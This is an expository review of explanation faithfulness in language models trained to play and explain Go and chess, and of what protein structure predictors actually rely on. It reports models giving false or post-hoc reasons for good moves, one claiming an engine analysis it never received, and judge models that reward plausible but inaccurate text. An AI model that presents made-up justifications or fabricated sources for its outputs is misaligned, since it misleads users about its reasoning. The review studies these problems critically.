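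Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, collected 373,919 forum comments and trained small models to extract tags from each one, such as whether the writer called the move good or a blunder, and which other moves the writer suggested. They then trained a commentary model to write the comment from the position, the move and the tags. For a new game, the superhuman chess engine Leela supplied the tags, so the verdict on a move came from Leela and only the wording came from amateurs.

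Crowdworkers who could solve simple chess puzzles preferred the new system to the 2018 model in at least 72 of 100 comparisons for each type of comment. They also compared it with a version that received no information about the game. For descriptions of the move, they preferred the full system in only 55 of 100 comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. Evidently a comment can be fairly plausible even if it has nothing to do with the board.

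Lee and colleagues tested descriptions, judgements and comparisons, but not rationales. They expected the untested types of comment to be wrong without further tags, and no tag encoded the reason for a move. A comment could judge a move correctly and still give a bad reason. One correctly called a move good but then made a false claim about which White rooks could move.

### Teaching a language model to play Go

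LoGos is a language model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that plays Go and explains its moves. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) describe making it from Qwen2.5, a general-purpose language model. They used two sizes of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Ma and colleagues started with over 10 million positions from games by professionals and top amateurs. For each position, KataGo supplied candidate moves, each with a likely continuation and a win rate. A script turned this into fixed-format text that listed the player to move, went through several candidates and their continuations, and ended with the candidate that had the highest win rate. A second collection contained 100,000 human comments on Go positions. They mixed both with long worked solutions to problems in fields such as mathematics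 and programming, and trained Qwen2.5 to imitate the mixture. The model reasoned about Go at length, as it did about mathematics, but it still chose moves like a beginner.

The next phase was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different responses and training makes the more successful ones more likely. The model wrote 16 responses to each position, and each had to end with a move and an estimate of its win rate. If the move was KataGo's first choice, the reward was

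1 − 0.1 · 10e / (1 + 10e),

where e is the difference between the model's estimate and KataGo's. For KataGo's second or third choice, the reward starts from 0.8 instead of 1, and it loses a further

0.2 · 10d / (1 + 10d),

where d is the win rate that the move gives up compared with the best one. The fourth to tenth choices start from 0.6. Any other move gets 0.1, and a response in the wrong format gets nothing. Suppose the model picks KataGo's second choice, which gives up 2 percentage points, and misjudges its win rate by 5 points. Then d = 0.02, e = 0.05, and the reward is about 0.73.

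This formula does not score the explanation. Ma and colleagues gave no reward for using Go terms correctly, because they knew of no language model that understood the terms well enough to judge. Training still affects the explanation, since it makes every word of a successful response more likely. It tends to keep sentences that help the model find good moves, but it can also keep false sentences that make no difference to the move. The reward also did not discourage irrelevant description. In one response, LoGos weighs two answers to a Black attack while describing itself as a player who picks up a fan and gently waves it.

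A model probably plays better if it has learned to write out candidate moves and continuations. When Ma and colleagues replaced the structured texts in the first phase with bare answers, the smaller model stayed below 50% on their test of moves, compared with 88% when trained with the texts. This doesn't show which sentences in a particular response affected the move.

### Good moves with weaker explanations

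The test has 1,000 positions, and a move counts as correct if it is among the candidates that KataGo listed. The larger version of LoGos scored 88.6%, slightly above the 87.8% of a KataGo version that imitates professionals and top amateurs. The test is lenient, since a KataGo version that imitates beginners scored 67.4%, but scores on the test agree well with the results of actual games. The best general-purpose model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 34.3%. It dates from early 2025 and the other two leading models are older, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

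Strong amateur players also judged a sample of responses. They marked each move as correct or incorrect, and each explanation as correct, incorrect, or ambiguous if its accuracy was hard to determine.

| Explanation | Correct move | Incorrect move |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 3 |
| Total | 218 | 8 |

Of the 226 moves, 218 (96.5%) were correct. Of the explanations for those 218 moves, 121 (55.5%) were correct, 60 were ambiguous and 37 were wrong. So LoGos often found a good move without giving a good reason for it. The judges could only assess whether the explanations were true of the board, and nobody tested whether they were faithful to how LoGos chose its moves.

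Many of the errors are misused terms. In one position, LoGos correctly chose D17 but called it a star point, a term for certain marked points on the board, including the neighbouring D16. Ambiguous explanations tend to be too general. In another position, a player would say that the move at O4 cuts Black's stones apart and punishes Black for overreaching. LoGos wrote that it neutralises Black's attack and gives White a solid base. This isn't exactly false, but it could describe many other moves.

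Even a response that Ma and colleagues present as a success has problems of this kind. Black has placed the first stone of the game in the upper right corner. LoGos considers three replies, each in a different way, and gives all three a win rate of 52.3%. It chooses D4, partly on the principle of "corners first, then sides". The other two moves, D3 and D16, are also in corners, so this is no reason to choose D4 over them. In the English translation, LoGos describes D16 as an attachment, a stone placed directly against an enemy stone, although Black's only stone is on the other side of the board. It also attributes a win rate to "AI analysis", but no engine had analysed the position for it. KataGo's analyses were in the training data, and LoGos had learned to write as if it had been given one.

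A false explanation can also be more informative about the model than a true one. LoGos originally received the game as a list of moves, and its accuracy fell as the list grew longer. In a game against a professional-level engine, it was well ahead for 160 moves and then lost after several mistakes. One was a local reply, which LoGos justified by saying it had to answer Black's last move at H8. KataGo preferred H16, in another part of the board. The justification is wrong about the position, but it may accurately describe why LoGos chose the move. Ma and colleagues suspect that LoGos had learned the common pattern of answering nearby and had trouble taking the whole board into account, though they didn't test whether the stone at H8 caused the choice. Adding a grid of the current position to the input largely solved the problem of long games.

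Two newer studies offer better ways to examine explanations in Go. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) uses controlled positions to test whether a fine-tuned version of LoGos recognises Go terms, and how this relates to its evaluation of moves. A model might label every atari correctly and still not take them into account when choosing moves. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) uses about 10,000 games that stronger players reviewed for weaker ones. It pairs the reviewers' comments with KataGo's win rates, point leads, continuations and estimates of who will own each part of the board. A program could use such estimates to check a claim like "this move secures the corner", which can't be checked with a list of legal moves and captures.

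### Turning an engine's analysis into prose

In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) also begin with a chess engine's analysis. They use a language model as the teacher to turn this analysis into written step-by-step solutions, then train C1, a 4-billion-parameter model, on them. C1's accuracy rose from near zero to 48.1%, higher than its teacher's, and it used about a hundredth as much text as the models they compared it with.

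Tang and colleagues say that their method captures an expert system's full reasoning process and teaches C1 to give faithful explanations. This claim is too strong if "faithful" means reporting what caused the answer. A chess engine evaluates a large number of positions with a neural network, and a prose solution can at best report some of the lines it examined. When C1 later writes a similar solution, the move comes from C1's own network, which may work quite differently from the engine. An explanation can therefore match the engine's analysis closely without reporting what led C1 to the move.

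C1's play is also weak outside the kind of problem it was trained on. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), it lost all 32 games it played against engines. It avoided a serious mistake in only 38.8% of 1,000 ordinary positions. A model judge gave its English 4.94 out of 5.

### A language model that reads Leela's activations

Bhaskar and colleagues compared C1 with QUEEN, their own chess model of about the same size. QUEEN combines Leela's network, which evaluates a position without search, with SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model. New connections between them let SmolLM3 use Leela's activations at sixteen points while it writes. These activations come from both early and late layers of Leela's network, and SmolLM3 can use those for each of the 64 squares separately.

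At first, the language model can't interpret these activations. Bhaskar and colleagues teach it to do so with questions in four stages. The first stage covers where the pieces are, for example which ones stand on the g-file, and the second covers what they can do, such as which can give check. The third covers where the pieces would be after a sequence of up to eight moves, and the fourth covers what they could do there. A program generates the questions and their answers. On new questions, the model was right more than 98% of the time in the first three stages and 96% in the last. This phase changes only the connections and the model's new words for squares and pieces, leaving Leela and the rest of the language model the same.

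Without the preparatory questions, or with a written list of the pieces instead of Leela's activations, the model got the same rating as C1, which had lost every game.

The model still has to learn what an explanation looks like. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote explanations for 15,000 positions, and Bhaskar and colleagues kept the 8,602 that recommended a legal move without a serious mistake. They trained the model on these and then improved it in seven rounds, using an idea from the theory of sequential decisions. If V(p) is the value of position p for the player to move, then

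V(p) = max over moves m of −V(p after m).

The minus sign is needed because the opponent moves next, and a position that is bad for the opponent is good for the player. An engine can use this rule to improve its evaluation of a position by looking at the positions one move later. Bhaskar and colleagues apply the same rule to explanations.

In each round, the chess model explains a position and names three promising moves, then explains the position that each move leads to. Another language model, Qwen3.8, merges these three explanations into a new one for the original position. The new explanation must recommend the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest evaluation, and use the lines from the other two explanations to show why those moves are worse. The chess model then trains on the merged text so that it can write something similar from the original position alone, without first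 looking one move ahead. The next round repeats the process with the newly trained model.

The merged text reports a comparison that took place, so it is a reasonably faithful account of how this procedure chose the move. Once QUEEN has learned to write such a text directly, however, it no longer explains the three later positions first. It may still compare the moves within its network, but the text looks the same whether it does or not.

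### What QUEEN's moves and words are worth

Bhaskar and colleagues measured QUEEN's strength in Elo points, a chess rating scale. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds, with one drop. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on the same scale. The models' ratings are somewhat uncertain because each played only 32 games.

The table compares QUEEN with other models. A line is sound if none of its moves lowers winning chances by ten or more percentage points. A model judge scored conceptual coherence, which is whether the explanation uses chess concepts correctly.

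| Model | Elo | Puzzles: sound first move | Puzzles: sound whole line | Conceptual coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 2.94 |
| C1 | 514 | 43.2% | not tested | 2.16 |

QUEEN finds good first moves much more often than the other models, but its lead almost disappears when the whole line has to be sound. In about 23% of the puzzles, it recommended a sound move but supported it with a line that contained a serious mistake. Gemini did this in about 16% of the puzzles and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 17%. In ordinary positions, QUEEN did it about 30% of the time. The comparison between models isn't perfectly fair, because a longer line has more room for mistakes. But QUEEN's lines will fairly often mislead a student who plays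 through them to see why a move works.

The results for concepts are worse. QUEEN scored below GPT-5.6 Luna, which is almost 900 Elo points weaker. On the judge's scale, a 3 means that the explanation is generally right but contains serious conceptual errors. The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which also had the highest score and had written QUEEN's first examples, so Sol's lead over the others is somewhat suspect. QUEEN's errors are easy to find without a judge. In a sample explanation that Bhaskar and colleagues print, QUEEN writes that a black knight on f8 "is still on its starting square", but Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

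Such errors can survive the training procedure. Stockfish checks the moves at several points, and a program cuts off a line before its first serious mistake, but the instructions to Qwen3.8 forbid it to add chess knowledge or repair the analysis. If one of the three explanations wrongly calls a square an outpost, the claim can pass into the merged text and then into the next version of QUEEN, as long as the moves are good.

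Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a model without GPT-5.6 Sol's examples. They used Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation to compute how each move changes features such as king safety and pawn structure, and templates to put the largest changes into words. This model was stronger than the one trained on Sol's examples before the first round of merging, at 2115 Elo against 1782, and was still ahead after the third. Although its initial training examples described computed changes, its later explanations also contain errors. One describes a bishop on d6 as "on the long diagonal", but neither long diagonal passes through d6.

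### Does QUEEN make up reasons for Leela's move?

QUEEN might read Leela's preferred move from the activations and then produce a justification for it, which would be post-hoc rationalisation. To test this, Bhaskar and colleagues collected 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were almost as good as the best one. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them. The researchers take this as a sign that QUEEN uses Leela's activations to make its own choice.

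The check makes exact copying unlikely, but it doesn't rule out imperfect copying. When five moves are about equally good, a small disturbance can change which one ranks first, so an imperfect copy of Leela could also disagree with it about half the time. When one move is clearly best, two strong players will usually agree however they arrive at it, so the check cannot distinguish copying from independent judgement.

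QUEEN could also be rationalising its own choices. Its network may determine the move before it writes the first word, in which case the reasons don't affect the move even though they come first in the text. Testing this would require changing the reasons and seeing whether the move changes. QUEEN's disagreement with Leela isn't evidence either way, but it does show that QUEEN's explanations can't in general account for Leela's choices, since in many positions QUEEN is explaining a different move.

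### What is lost when an engine's state becomes text

QUEEN gets Leela's activations, while most commentary systems get only moves and evaluations as text. *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on how much this difference matters. Its model, LLAMIA, is a general-purpose language model that can consult Leela at any point while it reasons, about the current position or a hypothetical one. Leela returns a short text listing the top moves with their probabilities and values, along with 32 blocks of numbers that a small network computes from the activations in Leela's second-to-last layer.

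A second model, LLAMIA-Verb, gets only the text. It uses the same language model, the same version of Leela and the same training recipe. Harini and colleagues call the difference in performance between the two models the "verbalization debt". The table shows it for the largest version, which has 14 billion parameters.

| Task | Measure | Text only | Text and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a human player's move | Percent correct | 45 | 53 |
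| Estimate a puzzle's difficulty | Rank correlation | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Estimate how interesting a puzzle is | Rank correlation | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Explain a move | Overlap with a human's wording | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Comment on a whole game | Score from a model judge | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Additional input alone does not explain the gain. When Harini and colleagues filled the 32 blocks with a description of the board from a network that isn't an engine, the commentary score was only 0.29. When they shuffled LLAMIA's own blocks, performance fell back towards that of LLAMIA-Verb. The gap also appeared in smaller versions of the models.

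LLAMIA-Verb mostly adopted Leela's top recommendation, whatever the task. When LLAMIA wrote commentary, it most often tried a hypothetical move, consulted Leela again and compared the two positions, which is a sensible way to explain why one move is better than another. In a small study, twelve skilled players made 180 judgements and preferred LLAMIA's commentary in 72.2% of them. They rated it 1.7 points higher for insight and 1.1 higher for accuracy.

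Harini and colleagues conclude that text is a structural bottleneck, because an engine's internal state cannot be translated into it faithfully. Their experiment supports a narrower claim. LLAMIA-Verb received a brief list of moves and numbers, and a fuller description, with the plans and weaknesses that probes can detect in Leela's activations, might have closed part of the gap. LLAMIA's own commentary is text as well, so whatever made it better must have been possible to put into words. (Bhaskar and colleagues use the same term more loosely, for the difference in strength between QUEEN and Leela.)

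Access to the activations also doesn't make the commentary faithful to them. LLAMIA could use Leela's activations to find the right topic and then write what a human commentator would usually say about it. For Go, Harini and colleagues connected a language model to KataGo and trained it to predict, but not explain, the moves of human players at two levels. It was right about half the time, around ten percentage points more often than the text-only version.

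### What each kind of training rewards

Models that learn by imitation, such as C1 and the forum-trained commentators, are trained to match their examples, so they also learn any errors the examples contain. Imitation also seems to teach models how explanations sound more readily than the chess behind them, since C1 scored high for its English but lost games.

LoGos's reinforcement learning checks only the final move and the win-rate estimate. QUEEN's training also checks the line of play, which is an improvement because the line is part of the explanation and can be wrong even when the move is right. Neither checks the words between the moves.

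Harini and colleagues reward the commentary itself. A language model scores it for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, using the engine's lines and a human commentary as references. This favours text that sounds plausible to the judging model. Since they use the same kind of score to evaluate LLAMIA, its score of 0.75 partly reflects how well it has learned to write text that such a judge scores highly. Hebbar and colleagues found that a similar grader often gave high marks to inaccurate commentary.

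Trainers should be able to reward true statements more directly. QUEEN's questions already do this for where pieces stand and what they attack, and trainers could similarly use chess programs to check the claims in a full explanation. The test that Press and Golubev used to score BinProp might work for broader ideas, if trainers can keep the model from exploiting it.

Even that would not reward faithfulness. Every training signal described here rewards two models equally if they give the same move and the same explanation, even if the stated reasons led to the move in only one of them. When nothing ties an explanation to the choice of move, it tends to become a rationalisation.

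## What explains a protein's shape, and whether predictors rely on it

Commentators explain a Go move using what players already know about the game. Biochemistry and evolutionary biology explain a protein's shape in three ways, by the energy of the shape, the path the chain takes to reach it, and the evolutionary history of related proteins. A folding model may predict the right structure without relying on all three. To find out what these models rely on, researchers have changed the inputs and compared the outputs with what is known about real proteins.

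### Energy, path and ancestry

According to the thermodynamic answer, a protein has its shape because no other shape of the chain has a lower free energy. Free energy reflects both the forces between the atoms and the number of ways in which the chain and the surrounding water can arrange themselves. If the same chain can take shapes A and B, with free energies G_A and G_B, then at equilibrium

(time spent in A) / (time spent in B) = e^((G_B − G_A) / kT),

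where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. If G_A is lower by 5kT, the chain spends about 150 times as long in A as in B.

In a classic 1961 experiment, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues studied how the unfolded enzyme ribonuclease folds again. As Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi note in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021), the experiment showed that a protein's sequence encodes its folded structure, with important exceptions. In principle, one could therefore predict a structure by calculating the free energy of every possible shape and choosing the shape with the lowest. Roney and Ovchinnikov explain in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (2022) that this is hard in practice because an energy function that is both accurate and fast enough to compute is difficult to write, and because the number of possible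 shapes is astronomically large.

A real chain can't try every shape either. The kinetic answer describes the path it takes instead. Some proteins fold in a single step, with most of the contacts forming together, while others pass through a partly folded intermediate. Experimenters can measure how fast a protein folds. They can also tell which parts of an intermediate have folded, because the unfolded parts exchange hydrogen atoms with the surrounding water more easily.

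The evolutionary answer starts from the protein's relatives in other species, which usually have a similar shape but a somewhat different sequence. Suppose a positively charged residue touches a negatively charged one. If a mutation makes the first residue negative, the two repel each other, and a later mutation that makes the second positive may restore the attraction. Over many such events, the two positions change together. This coevolution appears as a correlation between two columns of the alignment.

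Two positions can also be correlated without touching, if both of them touch a third. To separate direct from indirect correlations, researchers fit a single model to the whole alignment:

P(a₁, …, a_L) ∝ exp( Σ h_i(a_i) + Σ W_ij(a_i, a_j) ).

Here a_i is the amino acid at position i, h_i describes which amino acids that position favours, and W_ij describes which combinations the pair of positions i and j favours. Because the model fits all pairs at once, a large W_ij suggests that i and j really are in contact. *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation* (2011) used such couplings to infer which residues are close together, then used this information to compute reasonably accurate structures for 15 proteins. Computing the structure of a medium-sized protein took less than an hour on a laptop.

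All three answers can be true of the same protein, but coevolution doesn't hold a protein together. The contact between two positions explains why they changed together, not the other way round. Evolution can, however, explain why the protein has a sequence that folds into this shape.

Training a folding model mainly rewards structures close to experimental ones, and doesn't require a correct free energy or a realistic folding path. AlphaFold2 takes an alignment as part of its input, and Roney and Ovchinnikov note that its accuracy drops considerably without one. ESMFold takes only one sequence, but its language model, ESM-2, learned to fill in hidden residues in a large collection of natural proteins, and knowing which residues tend to occur together helps with that task. So evolutionary information is directly useful for what both predictors are trained to do. They may also have learned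 some physics because it improves their predictions, but this has to be tested.

### AlphaFold2 as a judge of structures

Roney and Ovchinnikov think that AlphaFold2 did learn something like an energy function. They hypothesize that it uses the alignment to find roughly the right shape, and the energy function to refine that shape and score its quality. If so, AlphaFold2 should be able to score a finished structure without an alignment.

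They tested this on 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys, which are candidate structures of varying quality. AlphaFold2 can take a known structure as a template, so they gave it the protein's sequence with a decoy as the template and no alignment. They removed the decoy's own sequence and most of its side-chain atoms, because AlphaFold2 became overconfident when the decoy's sequence closely matched the protein's. They scored each decoy by multiplying AlphaFold2's confidence in the local details of its output, its confidence in the output's overall shape, and the TM-score between the decoy and the output. The TM-score measures how similar two structures are, from 0 to 1, and a value above 0.5 usually means they have the same overall fold.

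The ranking of the decoys by this score had an average correlation of 0.925 with their true ranking, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a neural network built for this task, and 0.760 for the energy function of Rosetta, an older prediction program. Without an alignment or a template, AlphaFold2's predictions for these proteins had an average TM-score of only 0.408, so it could recognise good structures that it could not predict. The score also did better than all the other methods on a newer set of proteins, so AlphaFold2 was probably not just recognising structures it had seen in training.

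This is good evidence that AlphaFold2 can detect whether a sequence and a shape fit together. It is weaker evidence that AlphaFold2 has learned physics, because Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" to mean any function that is best near the real structure and generally tracks how likely the chain is to adopt a shape, not a literal free energy. A network that had learned which sequence patterns usually occur in which shapes could have such a function too. *Protein folding* (2021) includes even Rosetta, whose developers wrote its energy function by hand, among methods rooted in pattern recognition.

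### Comparing predictors with folding experiments

Many predictors produce a series of intermediate structures before the final one, and the series can look like a protein folding. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) checked whether these series resemble real folding. They modified seven programs to record the intermediate structures for 170 proteins, and DeepMind supplied similar records for AlphaFold2.

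Experiments had shown that 90 of the proteins fold in one step and 80 in several. Outeiral and colleagues checked whether the recorded series matched, with contacts forming all at once for the one-step proteins and in stages for the others. They scored each program by the probability that it rated a random one-step protein as more likely to fold in one step than a random multi-step protein. Guessing would score 0.5. The best program, RoseTTAFold, scored 0.675, while a simple formula that used only the length of the chain scored 0.739.

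The programs did no better on other measurements. None predicted the folding speed of one-step proteins as well as chain length did, and proteins that folded later in Rosetta's series tended to fold faster in experiments. Outeiral and colleagues also compared five of the programs with experiments on 11 proteins whose intermediates are well studied, and only one program was better than chance at identifying which parts had come together in the intermediates. Roughly a third of the structures in AlphaFold2's series had atoms overlapping in ways that real atoms can't.

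An explanation that describes these steps as the protein's folding path would therefore usually be false. This doesn't refute Roney and Ovchinnikov, since a network could score finished structures accurately and still reach them by an unphysical route. Outeiral and colleagues allow that predictors may model the energy accurately near the final structure. Nobody trained these programs to reproduce the path. *Top-Down Machine Learning of Coarse-Grained Protein Force Fields* (2023) describes a different kind of network that learns the forces on a simplified chain. Because it simulates the chain's motion, it could in principle predict both the path and the final structure.

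### Pairs of motifs in a language model

ESMFold's success in predicting structures from single sequences raised hopes that it had learned the physics of how a chain folds. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, looked for evidence of this in ESM-2. Earlier work had found that ESM-2 does better on proteins with many relatives in its training data, which shouldn't matter to a model that calculates the physics.

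Zhang and colleagues first tested 18 protein variants that lack part of a normally folded region. One is myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, with two of its helices removed. In the complete protein, these helices shield oily residues from water. AlphaFold2, ESMFold and a third predictor all gave the variant nearly the same shape as the corresponding part of complete myoglobin, to within about one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), and left the oily residues exposed. A real chain would probably not fold this way, though nobody has determined the structures of these variants by experiment.

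The researchers then measured what ESM-2 had learned about pairs of positions. They changed each residue i of a sequence x to each possible amino acid a, and recorded how the model's score for every amino acid b at every position j changed:

J(i, a; j, b) = f_{j,b}(x with a at position i) − f_{j,b}(x).

If f were the alignment model described above, this calculation would return the couplings W. For ESM-2, the pairs with the largest values of J were usually in contact. Among the strongest predictions for residues far apart in the sequence, 80% were correct, compared with 67% for couplings calculated from alignments. ESM-2 has therefore stored coevolutionary information in its weights, although it never receives an alignment.

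To see how ESM-2 uses this information, Zhang and colleagues hid all of a protein except two short segments that touch each other in the folded structure. They then revealed more residues until the model predicted the contact again. Revealing the neighbours of the two segments worked about three times as well as revealing residues at random. For segments with centres 15 residues apart, about 16 extra residues on each side were enough to restore half the contacts. The predicted contact often appeared suddenly. In SusD, a protein that binds starch, the model predicted no contact between two helices with 13 extra residues revealed on each side, and full contact with 14.

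A sudden change like this looks more like recognising a familiar pattern than adding up forces. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 stores statistics about pairs of motifs, short stretches of sequence that tend to touch each other in folded proteins. They do not rule out that it also recognises whole folds, but it can predict contacts without doing so. The faithful explanation of a prediction may then be that two stretches resemble pairs that often occurred together in natural proteins. A biochemist would explain the contact differently, even when the prediction is correct.

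### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins have two stable folds and switch between them, often when they bind to another molecule. They are a useful test because a good energy function should favour both real folds over shapes the protein never takes. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024), Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues tested several versions of AlphaFold on 92 of these proteins. The more than 280,000 predictions included both folds for only 32 proteins, although most of the structures had probably been in the training data. AlphaFold found the second fold for one of seven proteins whose second folds were not in the training data.

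AlphaFold may miss a second fold simply because it never generated the shape and so never scored it, which makes a miss weak evidence that it hasn't learned an energy function. The confidence scores are stronger evidence. With the most successful method, about 30% of all structures matched neither real fold, but among those with the highest confidence the share was almost 70%. When one real fold was known to have the lower energy, AlphaFold2 favoured it only half the time, no better than chance. This limits what one can conclude from Roney and Ovchinnikov's decoys. AlphaFold2 may be good at recognising the usual shape of an ordinary protein without being able to compare the energies of two unusual ones.

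Chakravarty and colleagues attribute some of AlphaFold2's successes to memorization of its training structures. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, tested this with CFold, a network with the same design as AlphaFold2 but trained on fewer structures. For seven of the eight proteins they studied, CFold's training set included only one of the two folds. CFold predicted the other fold accurately and confidently for just one of these seven. For example, one end of the bacterial protein RfaH can form either helices or a sheet. From the full alignment, AlphaFold2 confidently predicts the helices, while CFold, which was not trained on the helical form, confidently predicts the sheet.

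AlphaFold2 may instead have learned better general rules from its larger training set. Schafer and Porter consider this less likely, because a network with the same design performs nearly as well on ordinary proteins after training on only 10,000 structures, and CFold was trained on more than 50,000. But rare second folds may require more data than ordinary ones. Retraining AlphaFold2 on its full training set minus these second folds would settle the question, though it would be expensive.

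Newer models have the same weakness. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reports that deep learning models still tend to predict a single dominant shape. The paper discusses programs such as AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, which predict the structures of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them.

### Sequences that should not fold

Another way to test whether a predictor relies on physics is to alter a protein's sequence so badly that the protein should lose its shape. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, tested AlphaFold 3 this way on 200 proteins. They replaced between 5% and 70% of the residues, mostly near the middle of the sequence, with unsuitable ones, such as large water-loving residues in place of small oily ones. They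 then compared each prediction with AlphaFold 3's prediction for the original protein.

With 40% of the residues replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. With 20% replaced, its average confidence was 0.62, above the 0.6 that users commonly treat as high. Its predictions of where two chains meet were more sensitive, and about half were wrong with 20% replaced. Feldman and colleagues also mutated 15 fold-switching proteins in regions known to control the switch, and AlphaFold 3 again mostly kept its original prediction.

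Nobody made the damaged proteins in a laboratory, and some may tolerate a few of the changes, but it is very unlikely that so many would survive losing 40% of their residues in this way. The reason for AlphaFold 3's behaviour is less clear. Feldman and colleagues suspect that it relies on structures memorized from training. Yet it was just as insensitive to the changes in proteins with no close relatives in the training data, which suggests that memorizing a related protein isn't the whole explanation. The alignment may also still indicate the original fold after the changes. And since nearly all the training structures were of stable natural proteins, AlphaFold 3 had few examples from which to learn what destroys a fold.

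ESMFold, which doesn't use an alignment, changed its predictions much sooner, between 20% and 40%. It may rely on familiar motifs, as Zhang and colleagues found for ESM-2. If so, it would lose the fold once the changes made those motifs unrecognisable, so the earlier change doesn't show that it models the damage better.

### Explaining a prediction by deleting residues

Tan and Zhang (2023), in *ExplainableFold*, tried to turn this kind of experiment into explanations of individual predictions. Biochemists often find out what a residue does by deleting it or replacing it with another. ExplainableFold does the same to AlphaFold2's input. To find the residues that a prediction depends on, it looks for the smallest set whose removal changes the fold:

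minimise ‖Δ‖₀ subject to TM(S, S*) ≤ 0.5.

Δ marks the residues to remove, ‖Δ‖₀ is their number, and S and S* are the predictions before and after. "Removing" a residue means labelling it as unknown, so the chain keeps its length. There are too many sets to try them all, so ExplainableFold gives each residue a degree of removal between 0 and 1 and adjusts these values step by step. In a second search, it looks for the largest set it can remove without changing the predicted fold. The remaining residues are sufficient for the prediction.

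Tan and Zhang compared these sets with randomly chosen residues and with the residues that had changed least in evolution. Each set in the first column contained about a third of the protein's residues, and each set in the second contained about half.

| How the residues were chosen | Removing them changed the fold | Keeping only them preserved the fold |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7% of proteins | 36% of proteins |
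| Least changed in evolution | 16% | 42% |
| ExplainableFold | 40% | 76% |

ExplainableFold's advantage is unsurprising, because it searches for sets of residues that do well on these tests. Its sets are still informative about AlphaFold2, since removing or keeping them affects the output. But a typical set of necessary residues has 83 members, and the method doesn't show what any of them contributes. A biochemist would want to know which ones hold the structure together, and how.

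ExplainableFold also searches for amino acid replacements that change the predicted fold and for ones that preserve it. The replacements that preserved the fold tended to swap amino acids of similar size and polarity, and the results had a correlation of 0.80 with an established measure of this similarity. So AlphaFold2's predictions partly follow real chemical differences. Tan and Zhang's claim that their method gives a "near-experimental understanding" of how amino acids affect structure is too strong, because every test of necessity and sufficiency compares one AlphaFold2 prediction with another. If AlphaFold2 is insensitive to damaging changes, as AlphaFold 3 is, a replacement that leaves the prediction unchanged could still destroy the real protein.

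### What a physical reason says about a prediction

The helices in complete myoglobin pack together and shield their oily residues from water. This is a correct physical explanation of the protein's shape, and it also helps explain why folding models get myoglobin right. Evolution kept sequences whose helices pack well, which left patterns in the sequences of related proteins, and the models learned from those patterns. But the physical explanation doesn't show what a model computed. The models predict almost the same shape for the variant with two helices missing, even though much of this shielding is gone. A language model that had learned biochemistry from textbooks could give the same explanation for both proteins, and it would probably be wrong about the variant.

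A physical explanation at least suggests an experiment, such as replacing one of the two charged residues that supposedly hold a hairpin together. If the prediction stays the same, the model probably didn't rely on their charges. A changed prediction is harder to interpret, because the replacement also alters the motif and how well the sequence matches its relatives. A model that had learned only which residues usually occur together might therefore respond in the same way. To distinguish these possibilities, an analyst has to leave the sequence alone and change what the model has computed from it, as Lu and colleagues did with ESMFold's internal representation of charge.

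## Tracing a structural decision inside a folding model

Lu and colleagues changed ESMFold's internal numbers partway through a prediction to trace how it arrives at a beta hairpin. They chose the hairpin because it is among the simplest motifs in which residues some distance apart in the sequence have to pair up.

### The two records in the trunk

ESMFold's trunk refines two records of the protein over 48 blocks, and the coordinate module then turns them into a structure. The residue record has a vector (a list of numbers) s_i for each residue i, with starting values from ESM-2. The pair record has a vector z_ij for each pair of residues i and j, which at first encodes only how far apart the two residues are in the sequence.

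Each block updates both records, and information passes between them in both directions. To update the pair record, the block computes a vector u_i from s_i and a vector v_j from s_j, then adds to z_ij a weighted combination of

u_i ⊙ v_j and u_i − v_j,

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. These operations compare the two residues. If one entry recorded charge as +1 or −1, for example, the product would be −1 for opposite charges and +1 for equal ones. The block then refines each pair's vector using the vectors of related pairs.

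In the other direction, the pair record influences how residues exchange information. When a block updates s_i, it mixes in information from every other residue j, and gives more weight to those with a high score

(q_i · k_j) / √d + β(z_ij).

Here q_i and k_j are vectors of length d computed from the residue record, and β(z_ij) is a number computed from the pair record. If z_ij indicates that two residues touch, β can raise their score so that they exchange more information.

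### Patching a hairpin into a helical protein

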